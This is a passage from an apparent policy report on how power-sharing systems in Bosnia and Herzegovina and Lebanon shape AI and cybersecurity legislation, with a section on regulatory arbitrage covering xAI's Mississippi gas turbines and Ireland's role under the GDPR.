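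A three-member Presidency, with one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb, conducts foreign policy, proposes the budget and ratifies treaties with parliament's consent. It has no vote on ordinary laws, which both chambers of parliament must approve. The House of Representatives has 28 members from the Federation and 14 from Republika Srpska, and the House of Peoples has five delegates from each people.

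The vetoes exist because Bosniaks are about half the population, and many Serbs and Croats would not accept a state in which a Bosniak majority could outvote them. The *69th Report of the High Representative* (2026) still calls security "stable but fragile". People outside these three groups, such as Jews and Roma, cannot stand for the Presidency or sit in the House of Peoples. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against this in 2009, but Bosnia has still not amended the constitution. Any amendment must pass parliament under the same vetoes, which makes the vetoes themselves hard to remove, an example of Scharpf's joint-decision trap.

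### An imaginary AI bill

Suppose a minister wants a law that makes companies report serious AI incidents within 72 hours and lets a new state office order dangerous products off the market.

The minister would first have to show that the state may legislate on AI. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (Seferi and Mirković, 2025) assigns responsibility for technology and digitalisation to the entities and cantons. The minister could answer that a withdrawal order is a matter of technical standards, for which the OECD says the state is mostly responsible, and both readings are arguable.

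The Council of Ministers, the state cabinet, would then probably set up a drafting group. When it decided in October 2026 to amend the money-laundering law, it gave a group from the state, the entities and Brčko six months to write a text, according to *Vijeće ministara BiH usvojilo strategiju razvoja upravljanja ljudskim potencijalima do 2030. godine* (2026), a report by Federalna, the Federation's public broadcaster. A member of parliament can skip this stage by introducing a bill directly.

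Under entity voting in the House of Representatives, the bill needs a majority that should include at least a third of the votes from each entity. Suppose 27 members from the Federation and three from Republika Srpska vote for it, and the other eleven from Republika Srpska vote against. It has 30 of the 42 votes but is two short of the five it needs from Republika Srpska. The speaker and two deputies then have three days to find a compromise. If they cannot, a simple majority is enough unless at least two-thirds of either entity's members vote against. For Republika Srpska that means ten members, so the eleven opponents block the bill.

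The bill would have passed if two of the eleven had stayed away from the final vote. Because the first test depends on the number of supporters and the second on the number of opponents, a party that dislikes a bill but doesn't want to be blamed for stopping it can let it through by abstaining in the final vote.

The House of Peoples cannot meet without at least three delegates from each people, so three Serbs, three Croats or three Bosniaks can stop its work by not attending. If it does meet, the entity test applies again. Three of a people's five delegates can also declare the bill destructive of that people's vital interest, after which it needs a majority within each of the three groups. If another group disputes the declaration and a small committee cannot settle the matter in five days, the dispute goes to the Constitutional Court. The constitution does not define a vital interest.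 A rule about AI in schools could touch on language, which would be a plausible ground for a declaration, but a duty to report incidents would be hard to challenge this way.

| Stage | What the bill needs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Ministers | A decision to send it to parliament | The governing parties |
| House of Representatives | A majority that passes the entity test | Ten members from Republika Srpska or 19 from the Federation |
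| House of Peoples | A quorum, the entity test, and a majority of each people if one declares a vital interest | Three delegates of one people |
| Constitutional Court | A ruling that the state has the power, if anyone challenges it | A majority of the judges |
| Enforcement | Inspectors on the ground | An entity that refuses to cooperate |

In one respect, the table makes the process look harder than it is. If the same party leads the Serb members in both chambers, its vetoes count as one, as in Tsebelis's account of veto players who absorb one another. The number of veto players in parliament is therefore closer to three, one for each people's leading party, than to the number of stages. Croat parties rely on the House of Peoples for a veto because they hold too few of the Federation's seats to use the entity vote alone.

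Parliament does pass some laws under these rules. On 22 July 2026 members passed changes to labour law, identity cards and inspectors' pay, according to the Sarajevo daily Oslobođenje's *Zakon o Sudu BiH nije dobio entitetsku većinu, ide na dodatno usaglašavanje* (2026). At the same session a bill to create a separate state appeals court failed for lack of an entity majority and went to the speaker and deputies, as Federalna's *Sjednica PD PSBiH* (2026) reported. One session is a small sample, but it fits a familiar pattern in which routine changes pass and new state institutions do not. A state AI office would be a new institution and could be blocked in the same way.

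Even if a state AI law passed, it might not be enforced throughout the country. In early 2025 Republika Srpska's assembly passed laws to bar state police and prosecutors from operating in the entity. The Constitutional Court annulled those laws, and the assembly formally repealed some of them that October, but state AI inspectors could expect similar resistance.

### What exists on AI

CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Bosnia and Herzegovina* found no AI law, no regulator and no announced bill. No state-level AI law or strategy appears to have followed by early December 2026. The two entities' strategies set no limits on risky AI systems and mention AI mainly as something businesses should use more. The Federation's strategy for 2021–2027 also proposes an institute to research AI and monitor its development.

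Bosnia and Herzegovina signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, on 9 December 2025 (Council of Europe, 2025). The Council of Ministers had approved the signing earlier that year, according to *Councill of Ministers of Bosnia and Herzegovina Holds Its 81 Session* (Council of Ministers of Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2025). Ratification needs parliament's consent, so the entity vote applies again.

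In August 2026 the state parliament adopted a roadmap for its own use of AI, with help from the UN Development Programme (UNDP). UNDP's *Parliamentary Assembly of Bosnia and Herzegovina lays the foundation* (2026) describes training for more than 40 staff, internal rules, and trials of AI for transcribing sessions and analysing the media. The roadmap is a sensible office policy, but it places no duty on any company.

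*Srbija bi do kraja godine mogla dobiti prvi zakon o AI* (2026), in the Montenegrin newspaper Dan, reported that officials and experts presenting a draft in June 2026 thought neighbouring Serbia could have its first AI law by the end of the year. Bosnia has nothing comparable. Hadžib Salkić, a court expert on cybersecurity, said in Dnevni avaz's *Vještačka inteligencija postaje sigurnosni rizik* (2026) that no clear rules establish whether a programmer, operator, owner or public body is liable when an AI system causes harm.

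### Four levels of cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is Bosnia's closest test of how it would handle AI incidents. In September 2022 a cyberattack disrupted the state parliament and the Council of Ministers for two weeks. Two years later, the OECD's *Western Balkans Competitiveness Outlook 2024* (2024) found that only Republika Srpska had a cybersecurity law. The security ministry had drafted a state-level law, but there was no political agreement on adopting it or on a national computer emergency response team (CERT), which would help contain attacks.

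According to CMS, the state adopted a strategy for such a team in 2011 and created one on paper in 2017. The security ministry told Detektor (2023), an investigative news site, that the team would start work once it had the necessary resources.

Brčko's assembly held a public debate on an information security law on 24 November 2026, and the speaker expected to pass it by the end of December, according to Federalna's *Brčko jača obranu od cyber napada* (2026). He called it the first step of its kind in the country. Republika Srpska has had an information security law since 2011, so he presumably meant the first modelled on NIS 2, the EU's current cybersecurity directive. If he was right, neither the state nor the Federation had such a law by then.

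| Government | Information security law | Response team |
|---|---|---|
| State | Draft, still pending in 2024 | Military team; civilian team planned since 2011 |
| Republika Srpska | Since 2011, not aligned with EU rules in 2024 | Since 2015 |
| Federation | None in 2024 | Planned since 2018, not in place in 2024 |
| Brčko | Draft, November 2026 | Planned within the police |

If AI agents broke into companies in Banja Luka, the capital of Republika Srpska, and in Sarajevo on the same night, the Banja Luka company could call an official response team, but the Sarajevo company might have none to call. Having several teams provides backup only if one can step in for another, and the OECD found coordination between the existing teams deficient. This gap matters more for AI incidents because evidence disappears quickly. Salkić considers the first 24 hours decisive for saving activity logs and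 the model's exact version and settings, much of which systems delete automatically.

Some cooperation needs no vote in parliament. In October 2026, officials spent two days in Neum rehearsing a joint response to a serious cyberattack. According to Federalna's *Institucije u BiH testirale zajednički odgovor na ozbiljne cyber incidente* (2026), one lesson was that institutions can share warnings while keeping responsibility for their own systems. Sharing warnings this way is probably the most practical option available, but a rehearsal gives no one the authority to order a company to hand over its logs.

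### When two levels claim the same field

The dispute over digital signatures shows what could happen if the state and the entities both regulated AI. Since 2022 the state's identity document agency, IDDEEA, has issued signatures that meet EU standards, and Republika Srpska runs its own service. On 2 June 2026 the entity published a law creating a digital identity wallet, signatures and registers. Kemal Ademović, a deputy speaker of the House of Peoples, said that the law repeated provisions the Constitutional Court had already struck down, and asked the court to suspend it. In Federalna's *Ademović* (2026) he warned that other parts of the country might not recognise signatures issued under the law.

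State bodies were also in conflict with each other. That month the Personal Data Protection Agency issued orders against IDDEEA and the tax authority. IDDEEA replied that only the communications ministry could stop it from issuing signatures, and that the orders endangered tax collection and the courts, according to Federalna's *Rješenjima protiv IDDEEA i UIO ugroženi budžet, pravosuđe i digitalni sistem BiH* (2026). Oslobođenje's *Forto uvjeren da će Sud poništiti zakon o entitetskom digitalnom potpisu* (2026) reported that the communications minister, Edin Forto, accused the data agency's director of carrying out political orders. These accounts come from the data agency's opponents, and its director may have had good legal reasons.

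The dispute matters because a data protection agency is an obvious candidate to supervise AI. If Bosnia gave this agency the job, half the political class might distrust its first decision.

### The data protection law that passed

The same agency now applies a law mostly aligned with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so the state can pass modern digital legislation. Parliament adopted the law in early 2025 to replace one from 2006. The new law entered into force that March and began to apply in October.

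Bosnia adopted its version of the GDPR almost seven years after the regulation began to apply in the EU in May 2018. Serbia passed its version in 2018, but Albania, a unitary state with no ethnic vetoes, took until December 2024, so it is hard to attribute the whole Bosnian delay to the constitution.

The prospect of joining the EU was the main reason for the new data law. Bosnia promised to align its laws with the EU's in an agreement signed in 2008, applied to join in 2016 and became a candidate in December 2022. EU leaders agreed to open negotiations in March 2024, and the law passed within a year. The OECD had still recorded no progress on it in 2024, so the timing suggests that being closer to membership helped. The timing does not prove this, since Bosnia had made its promise well over a decade earlier without passing the law.

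The law was also easy to accept because it replaced an existing state law and used an existing state agency, so Republika Srpska gave up no additional powers. An AI law could win acceptance in the same way if it assigned the work to existing bodies, although the dispute over signatures makes the data agency a less comfortable choice than it was in 2025.

### EU money as a way past the vetoes

The EU has tried to discourage deadlock through its growth plan for the Western Balkans, which offers grants and cheap loans in return for an agreed list of reforms. According to Transparency International BiH's *Bosnia and Herzegovina’s Reform Agenda* (2026), Bosnia set up a body in November 2023 to write its list, with a deadline ten days away. A team with members from every level of government took over in January 2024, and the country adopted the list only in September 2025.

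Bosnia lost 10% of its allocation, about €109 million, for being late, and the allocation now stands at up to €976.6 million. Federalna's *Evropska komisija* (2026), an account of the European Commission's November report, adds that Bosnia had still not signed and ratified the necessary agreements. Bosnia will also lose the first instalment unless it meets the conditions by the end of 2026. The EU's ambassador, Luigi Soreca, gave the same warning in Oslobođenje's *Soreca upozorava vlasti BiH, izgubljena je još jedna godina* (2026).

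Money of this kind does little to overcome a veto because the whole country bears the loss, while the leader who blocks a reform keeps the power it would have taken away. The European Policy Centre's *Unlocking Bosnia and Herzegovina’s EU accession path* (2026) also blames the EU for applying its conditions inconsistently and letting the promise of membership lose credibility. The data law suggests that conditions work when they require a specific text and no group has to give up power. Adopting the EU AI Act would partly fit that description, but someone would have to decide which level of government enforces it.

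The High Representative can bypass parliament. Since 1997 holders of the post have imposed laws and dismissed officials. They established the state court this way in 2000 and imposed the communications law in 2002. But the High Representative, Christian Schmidt, announced his resignation in May 2026, and his deputy has been acting in his place since June. Ademović asked the office to intervene against the signature law and complained that he had received no reply. An unelected foreigner also seems unlikely to impose an AI law that no local politician has proposed.

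### Vetoes and the other causes

The state parliament passed only 12 laws in the year to September 2026, five of them by urgent procedure, according to the Commission's report, which attributes this to the lack of a functioning governing coalition. General elections followed on 4 October, and the parties must now form new governments. After the 2018 election, the state cabinet took more than a year to form. An AI bill would therefore face a crowded agenda even if every community supported it, and officials who expect a veto may never start drafting one.

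Cybersecurity allows a partial check on this explanation, because Republika Srpska cannot veto the Federation's own laws. The Federation still had no cybersecurity law in 2024. It also had no law on critical infrastructure, such as power and water networks, although Republika Srpska has had one since 2019, according to Mehović (2026), in *Razlozi neprihvaćanja zakona*. The Federation has ten cantons and ethnic vetoes of its own, while Republika Srpska is centralised, so the less divided entity did act first. But Republika Srpska's leaders also like to build state-like institutions, and that motive might explain its laws just as well.

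A comparison with neighbouring countries provides a second check. Serbia's information security law, modelled on NIS 2, entered into force in October 2025, according to the law firm Karanovic & Partners. North Macedonia also has a comprehensive cybersecurity law, described in BDK Advokati's *Comprehensive cybersecurity legislation implemented in North Macedonia*. The country gives its minorities a veto too, but only over listed subjects such as language, culture and education. Bosnia's entity vote applies to all subjects, including those on which the communities have no obvious reason to differ.

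Shortages of money and skilled people are the other large constraint. In 2024 the data agency had 11 staff to supervise the whole data law, and many complaints went unprocessed. Income per person is 36% of the EU average. Western Balkans Info Hub's *2025 Enlargement Package* (2025) quotes the Commission's finding that research capacity is "very limited", and the OECD reports that the technology sector keeps losing skilled workers to other countries. Salkić wants a new profession of court experts in AI, whom the country would first have to train.

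Finally, Bosnia has no frontier developer and little domestic demand for rules. Only 5.4% of its companies used AI in 2023. A state incident-reporting law could not regulate a training run in California, and a developer that objected to it could leave a market of three million people while losing little revenue. Vetoes are therefore a minor reason for Bosnia's lack of influence over frontier models, since a united country of the same size would have almost none. They matter much more to whether anyone in Sarajevo could investigate an attack by such a model.

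## Lebanon: the bill for an AI ministry

Bosnia and Herzegovina has no AI bill, so any prediction of how its vetoes would affect one would be guesswork. Lebanon, which shares power among religious communities, has had two since 2025, one to create a regulator and one to create a ministry. Neither had become law by early December 2026. The ministry bill was about to clear committee on 9 November when enough members walked out to end the meeting.

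### Offices by religion

Lebanon recognises 18 religious communities. By custom since independence in 1943, the president is a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shiite Muslim. Christians held six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims until the Taif Agreement of 1989, which helped end a fifteen-year civil war, gave each side half. Each community has a fixed number of the 128 seats, including 34 for Maronites, 27 each for Sunnis and Shiites, and eight for Druze. The cabinet also has equal numbers of Christians and Muslims. Lebanon last held a census in 1932, so these shares come from political bargains rather than a current population count.

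An ordinary law in Lebanon needs only a majority of those voting, and votes are not counted by community as they sometimes are in Northern Ireland and Bosnia. A bill can instead be blocked in the cabinet, by the speaker's office or through the rules on attendance.

Under the constitution, the cabinet should decide by consensus or, failing that, by a majority of the ministers present. Fourteen "basic" matters, including war, treaties, the budget, the electoral law and long-term development plans, need two-thirds of all ministers. The present cabinet has 24, so nine can stop such a decision. Lebanese politicians call such a group the "blocking third", although it has to be slightly more than a third. Nine ministers can also keep the cabinet from meeting, and they can bring the government down by resigning. Hezbollah, a Shiite party with its own armed force, and its allies brought down Prime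 Minister Saad Hariri's government this way in January 2011, when 11 of the 30 ministers resigned.

The blocking third matters less for AI than one might expect. Neither creating a ministry nor regulating companies is on the list of basic matters, and no single party holds nine seats in the cabinet that Nawaf Salam formed in February 2025. An AI treaty would be on the list, and a national AI strategy might be if somebody argued that it was a long-term development plan.

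### The speaker and the quorum

Nabih Berri, who leads Amal, the other large Shiite party, has been speaker since 1992. He sends each bill to a committee, calls joint committee meetings and largely controls the agenda of full sessions, so he can hold up a bill without anyone voting against it. After the Shiite ministers left the cabinet in November 2006, Berri treated the government as illegitimate and did not convene parliament for a legislative session until 2008. Parliament therefore could not ratify an agreement on a tribunal for the murder of the former prime minister Rafik Hariri, and the UN Security Council brought it into force.

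The constitution lets the cabinet get around a slow parliament by marking a bill as urgent. The president can then issue the bill by decree if parliament has not acted within forty days. But the bill must first appear on the agenda of a full session, which again depends on the speaker.

Smaller groups can stop business by leaving, because a full session needs 65 MPs. In July 2026 a session ended when the Strong Republic bloc of the Lebanese Forces, a Christian party, walked out, according to Tayyar's *فقدان نصاب الجلسة التشريعية في مجلس النواب بعد انسحاب نواب الجمهورية القوية*. Tayyar is the website of the Free Patriotic Movement, the Lebanese Forces' main Christian rival. Two months later, another Tayyar report, *هل يتوافر نصاب جلسة مساءلة الحكومة؟*, quoted unnamed sources who said that politicians were asking MPs to miss a session so that the government could avoid facing its critics. The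 sources may have been partisan, but any side with enough allied MPs can use this tactic, including the government.

### From a minister of state to a ministry bill

When Salam formed his government, he made Kamal Shehadeh, a Lebanese Forces nominee, minister for the displaced and minister of state for technology and AI. A minister of state sits in the cabinet but does not head a full ministry. Shehadeh's AI post had no clear mandate, according to *Artificial Intelligence, real obstacles* (Nasrallah and Succar, 2025), a report for the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI.

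In June 2025 two MPs from the Free Patriotic Movement, César Abi Khalil and Nicolas Sehnaoui, introduced a bill for a National Authority for Artificial Intelligence, which would monitor companies, set policies, protect privacy and define acceptable uses of AI. The authority was the closest thing to a regulator anyone had proposed, and the bill doesn't appear to have advanced since.

The government's own bill proposed a ministry. On 9 September 2025 Shehadeh said he had briefed President Joseph Aoun on the bill (LBCI's *President Aoun follows closely on proposal for technology and AI ministry* (2025)), and the cabinet approved it the same day. The ministry would be the first new portfolio since 1993, according to *Lebanon Seeks to Attract Global Tech Giants*, an article on the website of Kataeb, another Christian party. Four days before that approval, the Shiite ministers had walked out of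 a cabinet meeting over a plan to disarm Hezbollah. They returned for the 9 September meeting, according to L'Orient Today's *Government approves technology, artificial intelligence ministry creation* (2025), and there is no sign that they objected to the bill.

Parliament's technology committee studied the bill and a subcommittee amended it, but it was still pending in July 2026. On 6 November Berri called the finance, justice, public works and technology committees to resume work on it three days later (الأنباء's *بري يدعو لجلسة نيابية الإثنين.. وهذا ما سيتم بحثه!* (2026)). The ministry's powers and resources still needed to be specified, according to Libnanews' *Ministère de l’IA* (2026).

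The deputy speaker, Elias Bou Saab, who chaired the meeting on 9 November, told reporters afterwards that the members had studied the bill thoroughly and should have approved it that day (MTV Lebanon, *اللجان المشتركة ناقشت مشروعي قانونين*). But they disagreed about how to divide powers between the new ministry and an existing one, and a walkout left the meeting without a quorum before the vote. Shehadeh replied that the powers did not overlap and that those who left had taken a political position. He hoped the committees would meet again before Thursday, 12 November, when the full parliament was due to sit, but said the decision was Berri's.

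No such meeting seems to have followed. Parliament resumed its 12 November agenda on the 30th (Libnanews' *Parlement libanais* (2026)) and passed eight of eleven bills before it lost its quorum again, according to الأنباء's *رئيس مجلس النواب نبيه بري يرفع الجلسة العامة بعد فقدان النصاب* (2026). The ministry bill is not among the seven new laws that Tayyar named in *إليكم القوانين التي أقرّها مجلس النواب*, and it is very unlikely to be the eighth, since the committees had not approved it.

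Neither Bou Saab nor Shehadeh named the rival ministry. One candidate is the office of Fadi Makki, the minister of state for administrative reform, who attended the meeting. His office had opened its own digital transformation laboratory in February, according to UNDP's *Under the Patronage of PM Nawaf Salam* (2026). The telecommunications ministry would also have had reasons to guard its powers.

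### What the minister could do without a law

Shehadeh has been fairly active for a minister without a ministry. He presented a national strategy for digital transformation and AI in October 2025 (NNA (2025)). By August 2026 he was holding a second round of consultations on it with other ministers, under the title "The AI-Native Republic" (MTV Lebanon's *جلسة مشاورات ثانية حول "الجمهورية المتكاملة بالذكاء الاصطناعي"*). Numu, a technology training platform, had 15,000 participants by then (Addiyar's *منصة "نُمُو" تحشد 15 ألف مشارك.. لبنان يراهن على جيل التكنولوجيا الجديد* (2026)). Mohamad Najem, who runs the Beirut digital rights organisation SMEX, also points to memoranda of understanding with international technology companies, though these normally bind neither side. In July, Shehadeh spoke for Lebanon at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting, where he presented AI as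 a chance to build stronger institutions (Lebanonfiles' *شحادة يشارك في الحوار العالمي الأول لحوكمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026)).

The cabinet can go further where a law already exists. In October 2026 it adopted a decree on official documents and electronic signatures, as Lebanon24 reported in *مجلس الوزراء يقرّ مرسوم تنظيم المستندات الرسمية والتوقيع الإلكتروني لتعزيز التحوّل الرقمي* (2026). Parliament had passed a law on electronic transactions in 2018, so the decree presumably fills in details that officials had left open for eight years.

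Without a new law, Shehadeh cannot have a permanent ministry with its own staff and budget, or take over powers that belong to other ministries. He also cannot require companies to test models or report incidents, or fine them if they refuse. If AI agents broke into a bank in Beirut, he could call a meeting and ask the developer for its logs, but only a prosecutor or a judge could compel anyone to hand them over. The ministry bill might change little, because a ministry also needs a law to enforce. The MPs' bill for an authority came closer to addressing this.

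### Whether a ministry should come first

Critics think Lebanon should spend its effort on something other than an AI ministry. In L'Orient Today's *The formation of Lebanon's new AI ministry has the tech community divided* (2025), Najem said that technology helps a country only once it has basics such as electricity, roads and public health, and that the money could do more good elsewhere. Fadi Bizri, who runs a coding school, wanted a strategy, reliable internet and the rule of law first. In a 2026 essay, Najem asked what problem the ministry was supposed to solve. A commentary in L'Orient Today was titled "Lebanon does not need an AI Ministry, it needs digital governance".

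The gap in data protection supports them. The 2018 law has a chapter on personal data but did not create an independent regulator to enforce it. A ministry that encourages hospitals, schools and government offices to adopt AI would increase their use of personal data, and no one with adequate powers would check how they handled it.

Shehadeh answers that a country gets such rules by having a ministry. He told the technology site TahawulTech in 2025 that his priority was "building institutions", including legal and financial frameworks, better public services and a national digital strategy. In November 2026 he said that Lebanon needed the ministry whoever headed it. Nicolas Farhat of Berytech, a Beirut start-up incubator, agreed that somebody had to coordinate AI policy across the energy, telecoms and education ministries.

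The 2018 law lends some support to the case for an AI ministry. Nasrallah and Succar found that Lebanon had barely implemented its e-signature rules, and a law can go unused when no office takes responsibility for it. But this is a reason to set up an office with enforcement duties, and a data protection authority would meet that need more directly than a ministry that also has to attract investors.

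### Vetoes, war, money and routine

Other bills give a rough idea of how long the same parliament takes when it wants something.

| Measure | Period | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Banking secrecy amendment | Spring 2025 | Passed in less than a week |
| Parental leave and child care | Committee approval on 30 September 2026, passed on 30 November | Two months |
| Change to a law on Lebanon's stake in a European development bank | Original law of 5 August 2026, change passed on 30 November | Under four months |
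| AI ministry | Cabinet approval on 9 September 2025, still pending | Almost 15 months |
| Information law | Introduced in 2010, still pending in April 2026 | About 16 years |

The periods do not all start at the same stage. The joint committees approved the parental leave bill in September (الأنباء's *اللجان المشتركة تقر تعزيز سياسات الرعاية و"الفرعية" تتابع درس قانون الانتخابات الاثنين* (2026)), and the two months exclude any time it had already spent with them. The AI bill's progress is still not unusually slow for Lebanon, though parliament can move faster. As Nasrallah and Succar point out, MPs changed the banking law quickly because the International Monetary Fund demanded it, while nobody abroad was withholding money over an AI ministry.

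The war is a weak explanation for the delay, because parliament kept working during it. On 15 July 2026, with people still dying in the fighting between Israel and Hezbollah, parliament cancelled the year's official exams and passed bills on customs and on compensation for war victims (L’Orient Today's *Parliament passes exam and customs bills* (2026)). Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that month that the abolition of the death penalty was within reach. The war probably pushed AI down the agenda, and it certainly helped the critics, who argue that a country in crisis should restore electricity first (L’Orient Today's *Lebanon’s AI Ministry*).

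The dispute that stopped the bill in November was about powers, and Bou Saab mentioned no disagreement over cost. Lebanon's financial collapse does make any new ministry look like a luxury, since the state defaulted on its foreign debt in 2020 and the currency has lost nearly all its value.

Ordinary committee work took up most of the time. In June 2025, Nasrallah and Succar described how bills go from committee to subcommittee and back, and how MPs postpone meetings because too few turn up. The ministry bill then followed almost exactly that course for fourteen months. The information law has fared worse. In April 2026 an Amal MP submitted a new version that surprised even the information minister, and the joint committees postponed the law again (L'Orient Today (2026)).

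The walkout on 9 November worked as a veto, but not clearly a religious one, since the reports do not name the members who left. The two AI bills came from politicians of rival Christian parties, so competition within one community may matter as much as distrust between communities. Berri could have put the bill before the committees earlier or called them back sooner, but nothing shows that he opposes it, and he put it on the agenda in November.

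Power-sharing may still have made the quarrel harder to settle. Lebanese parties bargain over ministries whenever they form a government, so moving a power between ministries can also move influence between factions. Ministries in undivided states fight over powers too, but a prime minister there can usually impose a settlement. Salam cannot impose one on parliament, where Berri has to reconvene the four committees and enough members have to stay to vote.

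## Companies choosing between jurisdictions

Bosnia and Lebanon have no AI rules that a company might want to avoid. But where several governments regulate an industry, companies can sometimes choose which one to deal with. A common objection to divided authority is that AI developers will do this. Most of the good evidence about such choices concerns company law, pollution and privacy rather than AI safety.

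### When moving pays

Regulatory arbitrage works when a company can move the regulated activity, the rule depends on where the activity takes place rather than where customers live, and the gain exceeds the cost of moving.

Company law meets all three conditions. An American firm can incorporate in any state by filing papers, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders wherever the firm operates. Most large American companies have chosen Delaware. In 1974 the legal scholar William Cary called the result a race for the bottom, in which states competed to please managers. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company with bad rules, so managers had a reason to choose good ones. Winter's argument works for shareholders because they can refuse to buy, but it doesn't apply to people who never dealt with the company, such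 as the neighbours of a power plant.

Factories are much harder to move. In 1995 the economist Adam Jaffe and colleagues reviewed the research on American industry and found little evidence that environmental rules had done much harm to its competitiveness, partly because compliance was a small share of most firms' costs. But Rema Hanna estimated in 2010 that tighter American air pollution rules led the multinationals they covered to increase their foreign assets by about 5% and foreign output by about 9%.

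A company cannot escape a rule that depends on where a product is sold by moving its factory. The political scientist David Vogel called the consequence the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). California's strict emission limits spread because carmakers could not afford to give up the state's market, and designing separate cars for every state was expensive. Companies that already met a strict standard also had a reason to want it imposed on their rivals. In Vogel's example, German carmakers built cleaner cars for the American market and then supported stricter limits in Europe.

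Software weakens one part of this mechanism, because a developer can easily offer different versions in different places. A chatbot can check users' ages in one country and not in another. But training happens once for all markets, so a large market that requires a safer training process may make the model safer for everyone. A rule tied to sale doesn't apply to a model that the developer never sells, such as the prototype that helped attack Hugging Face. A developer's location matters most during training and internal use.

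### xAI's power plant across the state line

The best-documented case of an AI developer using a state border involves electricity. Elon Musk's xAI trains its chatbot Grok in Memphis, Tennessee. Its second data centre there, Colossus 2, is just north of the Mississippi line, and most of the gas turbines that power it are about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi.

xAI had used turbines in Memphis first. Its original data centre, Colossus 1, opened in June 2024, and local officials held that an exemption let the company run temporary turbines for up to 364 days without a permit, as Fortune (2025) reported. Lawyers at the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, said that no such exemption existed for turbines. They counted 35 machines from the air. In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health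 leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025).

By then xAI was planning power for the second site. Hardiman reported in *Chamber: xAI does not plan to use turbines at Whitehaven site* that documents showed the company had considered dozens of turbines there. The Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, denied that any were planned.

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing xAI, and its *Complaint* (2026) gives this account of what happened next. An xAI subsidiary bought the Southaven site in July 2025. On 25 July an xAI vice president wrote to Mississippi's environmental regulator about the company's plans. Four days later the regulator replied that the turbines needed no permit because they were "mobile", since each would sit on a trailer, and "temporary", since each would stay for less than a year. The first three arrived on 1 August, and 18 were supplying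 the data centre by November.

In August the subsidiary also applied for a permit for a permanent plant, which Mississippi granted in March 2026, less than seven months later. The temporary fleet kept growing, from 46 turbines in May 2026 to 69 in July, according to state inspectors' counts reported in Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*.

So the company moved the power plant and left the data centre in Tennessee. Nobody has published an xAI document explaining why. *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk’s lofty ‘Colossus’* (Mathews, 2025) reported that the Memphis utility was still working to meet xAI's first request for power when the company announced an expansion. The slow supply of grid power explains why xAI wanted its own turbines, but not why it put them in Mississippi.

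Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, an analysis of the data centre industry, point to the opposition in Memphis. They also note that the Southaven site had been a Duke Energy power plant, which would have made it attractive under any rules. Epoch AI is more cautious in *Colossus 2* (2026), saying that xAI chose the location "possibly to secure faster approval".

The written rules were similar on both sides of the state line. Both local regulators accepted about a year without a permit, and the federal Clean Air Act set the same minimum for both. The Greater Memphis Chamber credited the city's "business-friendly regulatory environment" for the Colossus 1 permit. In a letter to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Senator Sheldon Whitehouse quoted an xAI manager describing the Southaven plan as a copy of what the company had done at Colossus 1. The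 move probably gained xAI a new site, another twelve months without a permit and a regulator whom nobody had yet threatened to sue, so it was arbitrage between enforcers of the same law more than between different laws.

A rough calculation shows why time mattered. Cleanview, an energy data firm that Scientific American cites, estimates that AI data centres can earn $10–12 million a year per megawatt. The first 27 turbines could produce 495 megawatts, enough to support revenue of about $5–6 billion a year, or $14–16 million a day. The maximum penalty under the Clean Air Act is $124,426 a day for each violation, so even if a court treated every turbine as a separate violation, the fine would be about $3.4 million a day. Revenue is not profit, and the chips cost tens of billions of dollars, but the comparison suggests that fines alone would not have stopped xAI and that an order to switch off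 the turbines would be a much greater threat.

The turbines' pollution affected people living nearby. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) estimates that the first 27 turbines, which had no permits, could emit about 1,730 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog. The permanent plant, with 41 turbines and more than twice the capacity, would emit almost 425 tons by the company's modelling. On these figures, the turbines without permits emitted about ten times as much per megawatt. Their exhaust also drifts into Tennessee, where officials have no authority over a plant in Mississippi.

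Several other authorities could have corrected Mississippi's decision. In a January 2026 passage that the NAACP quoted, the EPA stated that it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources. Mississippi's air chief told the Memphis Flyer that the new federal rule did not oblige the state to require permits. The EPA is not publicly known to have taken any enforcement action.

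The Clean Air Act also lets private citizens sue, and the NAACP did so in April. In June the Department of Justice tried to end the case. *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argued that enforcing federal law belongs to the executive, that Grok supports military operations, and that Mississippi also opposed the suit. If the court had agreed, the Justice Department would have gained a veto over citizen suits of this kind.

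The court refused on 19 October. Eleven days later Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She found that the plant was not a "mobile source" and that Mississippi's view did not bind the court. The ruling let the case continue but did not order xAI to turn anything off. Landau's argument for overlapping authorities holds up here, though the backup took fifteen months to reach a conclusion that the first regulator could have reached in July 2025.

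### Ireland and the lead-authority rule

Under the GDPR, a company active in several EU member states deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where it has its main establishment. For Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and many others, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Most had come to Ireland years before the GDPR, partly for its low corporate tax, so they did not move there to escape privacy law.

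Some companies changed their legal arrangements in response to the GDPR, which costs much less than moving physical equipment such as turbines. In April 2018, a month before the GDPR applied, Facebook changed the contracts of about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America so that they dealt with its American company instead of its Irish one. Facebook said it would offer everyone the same privacy protections, but those users lost the chance to complain under the GDPR.

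The Irish commission investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and Ireland does not accept the objections, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by a two-thirds vote, or by a simple majority if it misses its deadline. Ireland therefore cannot veto the outcome, but the board cannot vote until Ireland produces a draft.

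| Case | Time to Irish decision | Fine in Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|
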